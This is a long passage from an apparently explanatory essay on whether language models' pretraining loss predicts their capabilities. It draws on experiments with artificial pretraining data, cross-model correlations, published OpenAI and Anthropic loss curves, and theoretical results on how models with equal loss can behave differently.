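The controls rule out some simpler explanations. Training first on random strings made the later loss on English worse, so not every warm-up helps. Sequences that copied the frequencies of single brackets, pairs or triples, but not the rule, worked less well than sequences that followed it. Hu and colleagues also looked for the mechanism in the network's attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another. They identified the half of the heads that mattered most for brackets and, after training on English, switched off the rest. This model did better on English than models that kept a random half, which suggests that the network had reused its bracket heads for English.

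Transfer was sometimes negative. Training first on random strings, each followed by an exact copy, raised the loss on English, although it improved the model's judgments of grammar. The bracket sequences, which had helped, also became harmful if the first stage went on too long.

Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Pretraining*, compared a wider range of artificial data. They trained tiny networks on one procedure and then on a separate task, with these accuracies in per cent:

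| First stage | Retrieving an item from a list | Addition | Addition with digits reversed | Sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.3 | 59.1 | 76.4 | 82.7 |
| Removing duplicates | 18.9 | 53.4 | 44.6 | 93.5 |
| Cellular automaton (Rule 110) | 10.5 | 69.6 | 91.0 | 76.9 |
| Removing duplicates, attention layers only | 88.9 | 81.1 | 54.4 | 98.1 |

Practice at removing duplicates helped with sorting but badly damaged reversed addition, while training on the automaton had the opposite effect. In the last row, the researchers kept the trained attention layers and reset everything else to random values. Accuracy on retrieval rose from 18.9% to 88.9%, so the first stage had taught the network something useful for retrieval, but what its other layers had learned interfered. When the researchers shuffled the tokens in the artificial data, the benefit disappeared.

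Training first on 2 to 10 million artificial tokens also helped models learn from ordinary data. They reached the same loss as models trained without this stage, using only 55% as much web text, 67% as much code or 86% as much mathematics.

Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, used larger models, with up to three billion parameters. They filled small grids with random symbols and used a randomly chosen neural network to repeatedly update every cell based on its neighbours. Each sequence follows a different hidden rule, so a model can predict it only by working out the rule from the steps so far. A first stage of training on 164 million tokens of this data lowered perplexity on web text, mathematics and code by about 4% to 6%. It also worked better than a first stage of 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text.

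Benchmark results were more modest. After further training on school mathematics, the share of problems a model solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 36.6% to 37.9%. On a varied set of reasoning tasks, the share solved within four attempts rose from 25.9% to 36.5%. The gain in programming was not statistically significant.

### A better-tuned baseline

Stern and colleagues repeated one of the automata experiments with a 400-million-parameter model and got a similar result, a 5.4% improvement in perplexity. Then they reduced the size of the random numbers that initially represent each token. With this change, the model not trained on automata improved by 9.0%, and training on automata no longer gave an advantage.

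Stern and colleagues also tested whether artificial data are worth the computation. Most earlier studies added the first stage on top of the usual training on text, whereas Stern and colleagues counted both stages against a fixed budget. Starting with brackets, automata or code then never gave a lower loss on natural text than spending the whole budget on text. This held for an 881-million-parameter model trained on 50 billion tokens, and even when only 100 million tokens of text were available and had to be repeated, which is when artificial data should be most useful.

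Automata may have appeared better than text as a first stage because of how earlier studies trained their models. Those studies restarted the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights, between the two stages. Stern and colleagues found that this restart hurts a model that trains on text in both stages, so the comparison put text at a disadvantage.

Some evidence does show that the first stage puts something specific into the network. Lee and colleagues found that training on automata first worked better than starting from random weights that imitate simple statistics of trained ones. When Jiang and colleagues shuffled the weights within each layer after the first stage, which preserves their sizes but destroys their arrangement, accuracy dropped sharply. In Stern and colleagues' own results, training first on brackets or automata beat even the best-tuned baseline with 50 or 100 million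 tokens of text, when the first stage wasn't counted as part of training. The benefit was gone by a billion tokens.

### Why a few lines of code can save millions of bits

Structure shared between the two kinds of data can't explain gains of this size for an ideal compressor. A program that generates random bracket sequences might take 5,000 bits. Everything else in the bracket data is random and unrelated to English, so reading the brackets first could save an ideal compressor at most about 5,000 bits on English. Yet Stern and colleagues estimate that perplexity improved by about 2% in Hu and colleagues' largest experiment, which is 0.03 bits per token. If the gain was that large throughout the 1.6 billion tokens of text, the total saving was roughly 47 million bits.

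Training on brackets spares the network some searching, though the brackets can't contain 47 million bits of information about English. The network starts on English with mechanisms it would otherwise have had to build from English text. A compressor with unlimited time would gain nothing from this, so the results make more sense under a measure with a time limit, such as epiplexity. The saved searching would also explain why the benefit fades, since a network with enough text will build the same mechanisms anyway. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a formula for setting the initial weights might eventually replace the artificial data.

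The experiments therefore support a version of premise 2 that is more about learning speed than shared information. The original version is still the natural one for knowledge, such as the facts that an English and a French encyclopedia share, but experiments with meaningless data can't test it.

### Which structure transfers

The most consistent gains come from data that force a network to use its context by finding an earlier item, keeping track of what is still open, or inferring a rule and applying it. Chinchilla's results on images and speech also suggest this. It is less clear where the network stores these skills. Lee and colleagues found that the attention layers provided most of the benefit and that keeping the other trained layers, known as MLPs, made web text harder to learn. Jiang and colleagues found that the MLPs were more useful to keep for natural language.

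Compressibility is at best a rough guide to which data will help. Lee and colleagues sorted their automata by how much gzip could compress them. Code compresses to 32% of its original size, and the automata that helped most with it compressed to between 30% and 40%. Web text compresses to between 60% and 70%, and the automata that helped most with it stayed above 50%. The match is suggestive, but it rests on four bands of compressibility and very few kinds of target data. *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos* (2024) similarly reports the best transfer from automata that are complex without being chaotic. Gzip alone can't be used to identify such data, because anything random also compresses poorly, including the random strings that did harm in Hu and colleagues' experiment.

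We also can't tell from the saving on text which skills have improved. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) trained 254-million-parameter models first on formal proofs, brackets or simple algorithms, and then on about 100 billion tokens of educational web text.

| First stage | Final perplexity on text | Average accuracy on 17 language tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.183 | 77.3% |
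| Simple algorithms | 11.088 | 76.8% |
| Brackets | 11.074 | 80.3% |
| Formal proofs | 11.074 | 87.4% |

Training first on proofs or on brackets shortened the code for text by the same amount, but the model that began with proofs scored seven points higher. Training first on simple algorithms shortened the code almost as much but did not improve accuracy. The comparison with training that skipped the first stage somewhat favors the artificial data, because Cheng and colleagues kept only tasks on which at least one of the models with a first stage had reached 80%. That selection doesn't explain why proofs did so much better than brackets at the same perplexity, though it may exaggerate the difference.

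## Whether models with lower loss are more capable

Premise 4 says that models with shorter codes generally do better on the tasks people care about. Because this is only a tendency, exceptions like the models that began with proofs and brackets don't refute it. Researchers test the premise by comparing the losses and benchmark scores of many models. It holds well for base models, but much less well for models that developers have trained further.

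### Thirty-one base models

Earlier studies had mostly compared models from a single series, which share a design, a tokenizer and training data. Huang and colleagues were the first to document the relation between loss and capability across models from different organisations. They wanted text that none of their 31 models had trained on, so they took the newest they could get in 2023: 131 million characters of web pages, 98 million of code from GitHub (mostly Python) and 101 million of mathematics papers. They paired these with 12 benchmarks, five on knowledge and common sense, three on programming and four on mathematics.

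Every model used a context window of 1,900 tokens, both when compressing text and when answering questions. More context makes the next token easier to predict, so without this limit a model built for long documents would look like a better compressor, even though the longer window would not help it on the benchmarks, whose questions are short.

| Benchmarks | Text compressed | Correlation of score with bits per character | Typical error of a straight-line fit |
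|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 | All three kinds | −0.931 | 3.1 points |
| Knowledge and common sense | Web pages | −0.935 | 1.9 points |
| Programming | Code | −0.937 | 4.0 points |
| Mathematics | Mathematics papers | −0.953 | 3.1 points |

If the correlation were −1, every model would fall on one straight line, with scores rising as the code gets shorter. The squared correlation is the share of the variation in scores that the best-fitting line accounts for, which is 87% in the first row.

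That row is based on 19 of the 31 models, all general-purpose and drawn from nine series. The other twelve specialise in code or mathematics, and Huang and colleagues used them only in those areas. Seven of the 19 are versions of Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2. The versions within each series differ mainly in size, so the seven are not independent tests.

The result also depends on matching the text to the task. The correlation between mathematics scores and compression of web pages is only −0.62, so a linear fit accounts for 38% of the variation in scores. It is not very surprising that a model that predicts mathematics papers well tends to be good at mathematics. The compression argument requires a stronger result, because it is meant to explain how training on general text produces abilities in particular areas.

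The evidence from mathematics is also weaker because the fit leaves out Alibaba's Qwen models. Developers can raise a benchmark score by training on similar questions. Huang and colleagues cite a case where adding multiple-choice questions to the training data raised multiple-choice scores by over ten points but left scores on a trivia test unchanged. They looked for leaked questions by checking whether a model gave unusually high probabilities to even the least predictable tokens in them. Excluding models with inflated scores makes it fairer to test whether better compression accompanies greater skill, but it also means accepting that a developer can change the score without changing the loss.

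The restriction to base models matters most. Huang and colleagues give two reasons for it. First, a post-trained model predicts conversations rather than arbitrary text, so it is no longer a general-purpose compressor. Second, they cite a common belief of the time that a model acquires its intelligence in pretraining and that later training changes it little. Results from reinforcement learning have since made that belief hard to defend.

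### A curve for code

For code, the straight line is probably one end of a curve. Across many programming languages and kinds of task, the scores of open code models vary with the logarithm of bits per character. This relation appears when all the models first get the same light training in the answer format, so that none loses points for presentation.

Under a logarithmic relation, equal percentage cuts in code length bring equal gains. If halving the code length adds 20 points, going from 0.8 to 0.4 bits per character adds as much as going from 0.4 to 0.2, although the second step saves only half as many bits. Over a narrow range, such a curve is hard to tell from a straight line. Huang and colleagues' range was narrow because they included only well-trained models, whose overall code lengths ran from about 0.40 to 0.54 bits per character.

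The curve is consistent with the suspicion, raised earlier about Mahoney's argument, that the first bits a model saves come mostly from spelling and common phrases. If so, a small saving late in a model's development can matter more than a large one at the start. But the curve's exact shape is weak evidence, because it depends on how one measures ability. For instance, a percentage of correct answers can't rise above 100, however much the loss falls.

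### The levels in Pachocki's essay

In his November 2026 essay, Pachocki claims that surprising new capabilities come mainly from progress on compression. He regards tracking progress on compressors as "key to understanding the arc of advances in AI". His evidence is the loss of OpenAI's base models on the company's own code. The table lists the losses, in nats per token, that overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports from the essay.

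| Loss | Perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.7 | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 2.5 | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | Further transformative capabilities, which he expects |

Small differences in average loss can reflect large changes on individual tokens. Much of any program, such as closing brackets and repeated names, can be predicted almost with certainty from the preceding code. Suppose nine tokens in ten have zero loss. A drop in the average from 0.91 to 0.76 is then a drop of 1.5 on each remaining token, which makes the correct token about 4.5 times as probable.

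Pachocki wants laboratories to use loss as a shared measure of progress and as a basis for limiting that progress. According to the summary in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), he argues that loss captures a wide range of abilities in a single number and does not hit a ceiling as benchmarks do. He also argues that it can warn of abilities nobody has tested for yet, and that developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) agrees that loss has held up well as a measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

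The essay admits that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, does not lower the loss. A model can therefore solve far more problems by reasoning at length while its loss stays the same. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, OpenAI also concedes that the amount of held-out code is small.

A more serious problem is that Pachocki matched abilities to levels after the abilities had appeared. AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky responded that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which capabilities would fall where on the scale. The last row of the table, however, is a prediction, and OpenAI may soon be able to check it. According to 机器之心, an unreleased OpenAI model had reached 0.732 in November 2026. At that year's rate of progress, a successor would enter the 0.68–0.70 window early in 2027. But "transformative" is so vague that a failed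 prediction would be hard to recognise.

The published curve also has a long flat stretch. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same loss, although they are almost three years apart. Step-by-step reasoning, a surprising new capability by most standards, arrived in those years. At OpenAI, nearly all of that progress came from post-training.

### Equal losses and unequal scores

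Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki in December 2026 by publishing Anthropic's loss curve. He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but he objects to treating it as a measure of what the finished model can do.

His comparison uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges results from many benchmarks into one score. As *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains, the index relies on item response theory, a statistical method that places the difficulty of tests and the ability of test-takers on a single scale. A model therefore doesn't have to take every benchmark, and doing well on a hard one counts for more than doing equally well on an easy one. 机器之心 gives these figures from Kaplan's charts:

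| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

(The two companies measure loss on different data, so only losses from the same company are comparable.)

GPT-4o and o3 differ by 0.002 in loss but by 22 points in capability. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points below it. Kaplan attributes the gains at constant loss to large-scale reinforcement learning, which came after the stage where OpenAI measured the loss. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the reply that loss tends to give "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper ...".

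These figures show that we cannot infer a finished model's ability from its loss. They are easier to reconcile with premise 4 if it is read as a claim about base models. OpenAI released both GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 as chat models without the long reasoning of o1 and o3, and the one with the lower loss scores ten points higher. In these figures, a model with higher loss outscores one with lower loss only when it has had much more reinforcement learning.

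Anthropic's more recent models fit the premise better still. All of these date from the second half of 2026, apart from Fable 5, which came out in June:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model, August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
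| Internal model, November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The correlation between loss and score in this table is −0.95, about as strong as the one Huang and colleagues found among base models. Only one pair, Opus 5.5 and the August model, is out of order. But post-training methods presumably improved over the same months, and steady improvement in both stages of training would produce this pattern even if loss contributed little to the scores.

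### Accelerations that do not line up

If loss were the main driver of capability, the two should speed up and slow down together. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, checked OpenAI's data for this. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the losses, leaving out the unreleased model. The loss falls by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by the 0.156 a year mentioned earlier after February 2026, which is seven times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give a factor between four and ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

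Capability scores accelerated about two years before the sudden fall in loss. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts the break in April 2024, after which the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast. OpenAI's loss was hardly changing at the time. When loss fell in 2026, neither Epoch's index nor METR's own showed a matching break.

Epoch's index tracks the best model from any company, while the loss curve comes from OpenAI alone, so the mismatch between them is less of a problem than it seems. But Anthropic's loss was also flat from June 2024 to February 2025, and its models' scores kept rising.

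Reinforcement learning probably explains much of the 2024 acceleration, which roughly coincided with the first reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* cautions that several things changed within a few months. Developers used more reinforcement learning, models began to write out their reasoning, and users devoted more computation to each answer. One set of tests, which allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Recent reinforcement learning has not focused on that setting.

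Three METR researchers have proposed an explanation for 2026. Techkoll describes it as a hypothesis from a lightly reviewed research note. Models may differ in how well they use additional output tokens as well as in how well they predict text. Both abilities raise benchmark scores, and both indices let models write at length, but the loss reflects only how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's models have differed over time in the balance between the two abilities, so fast progress on one and slower progress on the other could leave the capability trend almost straight.

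The break in the loss may also have an ordinary cause. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem and could apply two years of accumulated research and unused computing power at once. In gw's view, the default assumption should be that the company was catching up, although gw does not claim to know this. The long-run figures are compatible with this explanation. The loss fell from about 0.91 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, an average of 0.04 a year.

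The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement, which is possible because the amount of held-out code was small. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts that it is an artefact, and Raschka takes the data as support for the view that pretraining has not reached a plateau. Anthropic's loss, which the company measured on different data, also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but METR finds the change less clear there, partly because Anthropic's loss had been falling more steadily before.

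### How much progress happens at constant loss

The comparison of GPT-4o and o3 shows that capability can rise at constant loss, but not how much of recent progress happened this way. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates that proportion using open-weight models, whose loss anyone can measure because their weights are public.

The sample consists of 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with between 8 billion and a trillion parameters. For each one, Ivanov measured the log-perplexity of its base model, adjusted so that the tokenizer makes no difference. He then fitted the formula

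score = *a* + *b* × log-perplexity + *c* × release date.

The last term measures how scores change with release date among models whose base models predict text equally well. The fitted value of *c* is 6.9 points per year on the Epoch index (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best score among open-weight reasoning models rose by 13.3 points per year, so *c* is 52% of that rate (interval 35% to 75%). Together, perplexity and release date account for 90% of the variation in scores.

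Ivanov's sample starts after developers had begun to use reasoning training, so it omits the jump from introducing it. Based on Anthropic's figures, progress at constant loss appears to have been faster during that transition. From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 Sonnet, the score rose by 10.5 points in eight months with no change in loss, a rate of nearly 16 points a year.

Ivanov's measurements do address one objection to OpenAI's curve, which is that recent models have trained more on code, so measuring loss on code makes them look better than they are. Ivanov used nine collections of text, all newer than the models' training data, and grouped them into web text, code and miscellaneous material. The estimate hardly changed from one group to another. Losses on the three groups were closely correlated, though losses on single collections were less reliably so. This result supports a general measure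 of compression more than the correlation of −0.62 that Huang and colleagues found between mathematics scores and loss on web pages. The two results do not directly contradict each other, because Ivanov predicts a broad index rather than scores in one subject.

These estimates don't show that better compression causes the other 48% of progress, because the coefficient on perplexity includes the effects of everything that tends to come with a better base model, such as more parameters. The coefficient on the date likewise includes the effects of everything that improved over time. Ivanov is also unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models, especially if a cap on perplexity forced their developers to find other ways to make progress.

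### Comparing losses between laboratories

Fable 5.2 has a loss of 0.237 and GPT-6.2 Astra a loss of 0.761. On Anthropic's index they score 179.4 and 176.4, although Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the public one. The threefold difference in loss comes almost entirely from what the companies measured. Faisal reports, citing Kaplan's reply, that each company uses its own data and units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable.

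The choice of tokenizer is one reason, as it was for the sentence about chocolate, and the text itself is another. OpenAI's held-out code probably resembles other code that the company wrote, with the same names and style. A model from another company could be just as good at programming and still need extra bits to encode OpenAI's conventions.

Even percentage improvements are hard to compare, because the unknown minimum loss differs from one text to another. Suppose two laboratories each report that their model's loss fell from 0.9 to 0.8. If the minimum is 0.7 for the first laboratory's text and 0.1 for the second's, the first model has eliminated half of its avoidable loss and the second only an eighth.

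Measuring loss on a shared text solves some of these problems but gives an advantage to models trained on similar text. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared models trained on different collections of text. They decided that loss on any fixed dataset would be misleading, so they used benchmark scores instead. Huang et al. and Ivanov reduce the problem by using several kinds of new text and adjusting for tokenizers. Both had access to the base models' probabilities, which outsiders can't get for most closed models.

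### Why the correlation leaves the cause open

A laboratory usually builds its next model with more computation, better text and what its researchers have learned since the last one. Any of these can lower the loss and separately raise benchmark scores. Suppose a larger network predicts commas better and, for unrelated reasons, can also keep track of more intermediate results in arithmetic. Across networks of different sizes, lower loss would then correlate closely with better arithmetic, even though the loss fell because of better comma prediction.

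Patel and Han separated some of these influences at small scale by training models with different combinations of the publicly known training methods and public text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better text reduced the computation needed to reach the same benchmark scores by a factor of 12, and better methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7. So a large part of the progress came from better training text, which would also affect the models' losses on almost any test text.

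Training computation alone is unlikely to be the common cause of lower loss and greater capability, at least in recent models. Kaplan holds that most of the growth in capabilities has come from algorithmic progress, and that a model's pretraining loss now reflects its ability much better than the total computation used to train it. If loss were only a stand-in for computation, it should not be the better guide. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that set new records.

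Cases where only the loss or only the score changes are more informative than any correlation. Reinforcement learning raises the score at constant loss. Conversely, according to 机器之心, Kaplan lists changes that would make a base model's loss look worse without weakening the model after reinforcement learning, including a different schedule for the size of the training steps at the end of pretraining. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could be arbitrarily capable otherwise. The models whose training began with proofs and brackets reached the same loss with different abilities, which is possible because equal loss does not determine how a model behaves (the subject of the next section).

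Pachocki's claim is compatible with some of this. If reinforcement learning harnesses what a base model has already learned, then compression could have supplied most of the raw material for o3's lead over GPT-4o. Whether post-training creates new reasoning or draws out what is already there, and to what extent, is a separate dispute. But under this defence, loss alone no longer measures the "raw material". To test this, one would have to give the same reinforcement learning to base models that reached their losses in different ways, some with more text, some with more parameters and some with better-chosen text. If models with equal losses then had equal scores regardless of how they were trained to those losses, that would support premise 4 much more strongly than any of the correlations do.

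## How models with equal loss can behave differently

GPT-4o and o3 have almost equal losses and very different abilities, but o3 had far more reinforcement learning. Even models without post-training can behave differently at equal loss, because loss doesn't fully determine what a model does. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) share the common view that good prediction is "necessary but not sufficient" for a real understanding of how the world works, though that phrase could mean several things.

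The claim that low loss is sufficient for an ability could mean that every model with low enough loss has the ability, however the model was made, or only that the ability appears when a developer trains an ordinary network to low loss in the ordinary way. The claim that low loss is necessary could mean that a finished model must predict text well to be capable, or only that its base model had to. The compression argument is about what ordinary training produces, so a proof that some strange model with low loss lacks an ability would not refute it. But a defender of the argument would then have to explain why training does not produce that model.

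### Prompts that never occur in training

Suppose texts *x* have true probabilities p(*x*) and a model gives them probabilities q(*x*). The model's expected code length exceeds the minimum by

Σ p(*x*) log₂ [p(*x*)/q(*x*)], summed over all texts *x*.

A text that never occurs has p(*x*) = 0 and adds nothing to the sum, whatever the model does with it. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) base their argument against sufficiency in *Position* on this fact. They call a property non-identifiable if, among models that fit the data equally well, some have it and others don't.

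One example is a small artificial language in which every string is some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as "aabb". Two rules define it: the numbers of a's and b's match, and no a comes after a b. The prompt "abaa" breaks the rule about order, so it can't occur in the training data, and the way a model completes it doesn't affect the loss. A model could still obey the rule about numbers by adding "bb", or it could break that rule too by adding a single "b".

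Reizinger and colleagues trained a small transformer on strings from this language, up to 256 letters long, then gave it every eight-letter prompt that cannot begin a valid string. The trained model made the numbers match in 43.7% of cases on average, while an untrained network never did. They also trained two other versions with an extra term in the loss, one to complete such prompts so that the numbers did not match and the other to make them match.

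| Training | Loss on valid strings | Numbers match after an impossible prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0215 | 43.7% |
| With practice at breaking the rule | 0.0223 | 0% |
| With practice at following the rule | 0.0199 | 83% |

The losses differ only slightly more than they do between repeated runs of the ordinary version, so low loss doesn't guarantee that a model will apply a rule in new situations. The experiment is weaker evidence against the claim about ordinary training, because the researchers had to add data to produce the model that always broke the rule. But ordinary training also gave inconsistent results, with the share of matching completions ranging from 34% to 63% over 20 runs.

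### Whether pretraining implies in-context learning

Very few prompts have zero probability in web text. If every text has some probability above zero, only one set of predictions achieves the minimum loss, and it continues every prompt exactly as the source would. Reizinger and colleagues prove that this guarantee fails for models whose loss is just above the minimum. Their example is in-context learning, which they define as learning a task from examples in the prompt. A prompt might contain "Gandhi was Indian" and "Jefferson was American", followed by another name, and the model has to supply that person's nationality.

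They start from a theorem that Xie and colleagues proved in 2022. It concerns documents that come from a mixture of simple random processes, one for each underlying concept. Under certain assumptions, a model that matches this mixture exactly will give the right answer once the prompt contains enough examples. Reizinger and colleagues then construct a second model that is almost as good a predictor but gives the wrong answer:

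1. Take the exact model and a prompt with *n* examples, where *n* is large enough for the model to answer correctly. Suppose it gives the correct answer a probability of 0.7 and the runner-up 0.2.
2. Copy the model, but at this one point give the correct answer slightly less than 0.45 and the runner-up slightly more. The copy's preferred answer is now wrong.
3. Work out the cost. With these numbers, the copy uses about 0.21 extra bits on average whenever such a prompt occurs. The cost of changing any one answer in this way is at most about one bit.
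4. Work out how often such prompts occur. The examples must have separators between them at regular intervals. If the probability of a separator in the right place is never more than some number *c* below 1, a prompt with *n* examples has a probability of at most *c*ⁿ.

With *c* = 1/10 and *n* = 10, the copy's expected code length is at most about a ten-billionth of a bit above the minimum. Longer prompts bring it closer still. For any margin above the minimum, however small, there is therefore a model within that margin that fails. (The gap for small tasks, described earlier, has the same cause.)

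The copy is odd because it fails after exactly *n* examples but would still learn from *n* − 1. One could make it fail on all longer prompts too, and the total loss would hardly rise because the probabilities of those prompts shrink so fast. But the theorem proves only that such models exist, and Reizinger and colleagues do not expect training to find them.

Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, seem to prove the opposite. They define in-context learning as a fall in loss as the model sees more of a text. The expected loss on a text is the sum of the expected losses at each position, and the loss at each position can't be lower than the uncertainty that remains given all the earlier tokens. A model that minimises the sum must therefore reach the minimum at every position. If the statistics of the source are the same at every position,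 extra context can't raise an ideal predictor's average loss, and must lower it wherever that context provides new information about later tokens.

Suppose each document records the flips of one coin, which is equally likely to be one that lands heads 90% of the time or 10% of the time. An ideal predictor has a loss of one bit on the first flip. If that flip is heads, the predictor assigns a probability of 0.9 to the coin that favors heads, and 0.82 to heads on the next flip. The average loss on the second flip is then 0.68 bits, and over a long document the average loss per flip approaches 0.47 bits. The model needs no separate training to identify the coin, because it can't reach the minimum loss without doing so.

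Riechers and colleagues trained transformers on data from coins and other simple processes, and the loss at each position converged to the curve they had calculated. In another experiment, each text was about either "Mr. Dursley" or "Mr. Wonka", and the networks learned to use the first name to predict later ones. A recurrent network, an older design without attention, also learned this, which supports the claim that the effect doesn't depend on the type of network.

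The guarantee applies to the average over all documents. When a model was trained on flips from many coins with different biases, its loss on a fair coin initially rose with context. The first few flips happened to favour one side, so the model treated the coin as biased until later flips corrected its estimate. How well a model learns one task from its context therefore depends on the other tasks in its training data.

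The two results differ in three respects:

| | Riechers and colleagues | Reizinger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of in-context learning | Loss falls as context grows | The preferred answer is correct after enough examples |
| Inputs | Typical texts from the training distribution | Prompts in a format that is very rare in training |
| Distance from the minimum loss | None | As small as one likes, but above zero |

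They don't contradict each other, because the altered copy in the proof satisfies both. Its excess loss is never negative at any position and adds up to a tiny total, so its loss falls with context almost exactly as the ideal predictor's does. It still gives the wrong answer to those prompts.

How similarly real models with equal loss behave depends largely on how closely people's prompts resemble the training text. Riechers and colleagues' argument covers prompts that continue a familiar kind of pattern, such as Sutskever's list of English words with their Spanish translations, but not prompts that define a new task with invented labels. The researchers leave learning outside the training distribution to future work.

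### Equal predictions from different networks

Two networks can give the same probabilities for every text and still differ in how useful they are for further training. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Hong Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) generated artificial text from known random processes so they could calculate the minimum possible loss. They trained networks to fill in a hidden word from the words on both sides until the loss was close to that minimum.

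In one experiment, researchers trained a network on sentences generated by a random grammar. The downstream tasks were to identify grammatical categories at particular places in a sentence's structure, using a simple classifier on the network's internal activity. The researchers also trained a network with an additional objective designed to make it worse at such tasks without affecting its loss. Finally, they calculated how well the classifier would do with a "lookup table", a hypothetical network whose internal activity is just the list of correct probabilities.

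| Network | Pretraining loss (minimum 3.196) | Accuracy on task A | Accuracy on task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training designed to harm transfer | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The lookup table has the best possible loss but the worst accuracy on the downstream tasks. The sentences in those tasks came from the same source as the pretraining text, so unusual prompts can't explain this result. The networks differ in how they arrive at their predictions, but the loss depends only on the predictions.

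In ordinary training, accuracy also kept rising after the loss had stopped falling, and larger networks beat smaller ones with the same loss by 2.0 to 6.9 percentage points. Hong Liu and colleagues explain both effects by flatness, which is how little the loss rises when the weights change slightly. Text is never fully predictable, so each batch of training data keeps changing the weights even at the minimum loss. Liu and colleagues prove that, for very small training steps, these changes move the weights towards flatter regions. The ordinary network was more than twice as flat as the deliberately harmed one.

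These small experiments used artificial text and networks that fill in missing words instead of predicting the next one. The differences were clearest near the minimum loss, which the researchers thought would take too much compute to reach on real text at the time. The losses that OpenAI and Anthropic publish are still falling. The results are therefore better evidence about what low loss can guarantee in principle than about what distinguishes today's models.

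### Predicting orbits without learning about force

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a very good predictor had learned the law behind its data. They simulated ten million sequences of planetary positions, each from a different solar system, and turned the positions into tokens by dividing each coordinate into 7,000 bins. They then trained a 109-million-parameter transformer to predict the next position. On unseen solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

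Under Newton's law of gravitation, the force between two bodies of masses *m*₁ and *m*₂ at distance *r* is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*². A model that had learned Newtonian mechanics should need only a few examples to predict forces. Vafa and colleagues trained the model further on the forces at 1% of the points in our solar system's orbits, and it predicted the forces at the other points poorly. They also trained it on the strength of the force in thousands of systems and used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of systems. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't depend on distance.

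A comparison method that received the true masses, positions and velocities did recover Newton's law. Vafa and colleagues gave the model two force values from each test system because a planet's mass has almost no effect on its own path, so the model couldn't have inferred the mass from the orbit alone. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, and the resulting formula was wrong again.

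This is strong evidence that the model had not organised its predictions around force. It is weaker evidence against the compression argument, because predicting these orbits didn't require force. The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, so each planet followed an ellipse, which Kepler's laws describe as accurately as Newton's do. The shortest program for these orbits may not use force at all. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa addresses only whether models have moved from prediction to understanding "so far", not whether they can.

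Ziming Liu and colleagues trace part of the failure to the bins. The network represents each bin with a list of numbers that starts out random, so the lists for neighbouring bins are initially no more alike than those for distant ones. In the model that Vafa and colleagues released, a coordinate's true value accounted for only 86% of the variation along the best-matching direction in these lists. The network's representation of a circular orbit therefore looked like a blurred cloud, which made distances hard to calculate.

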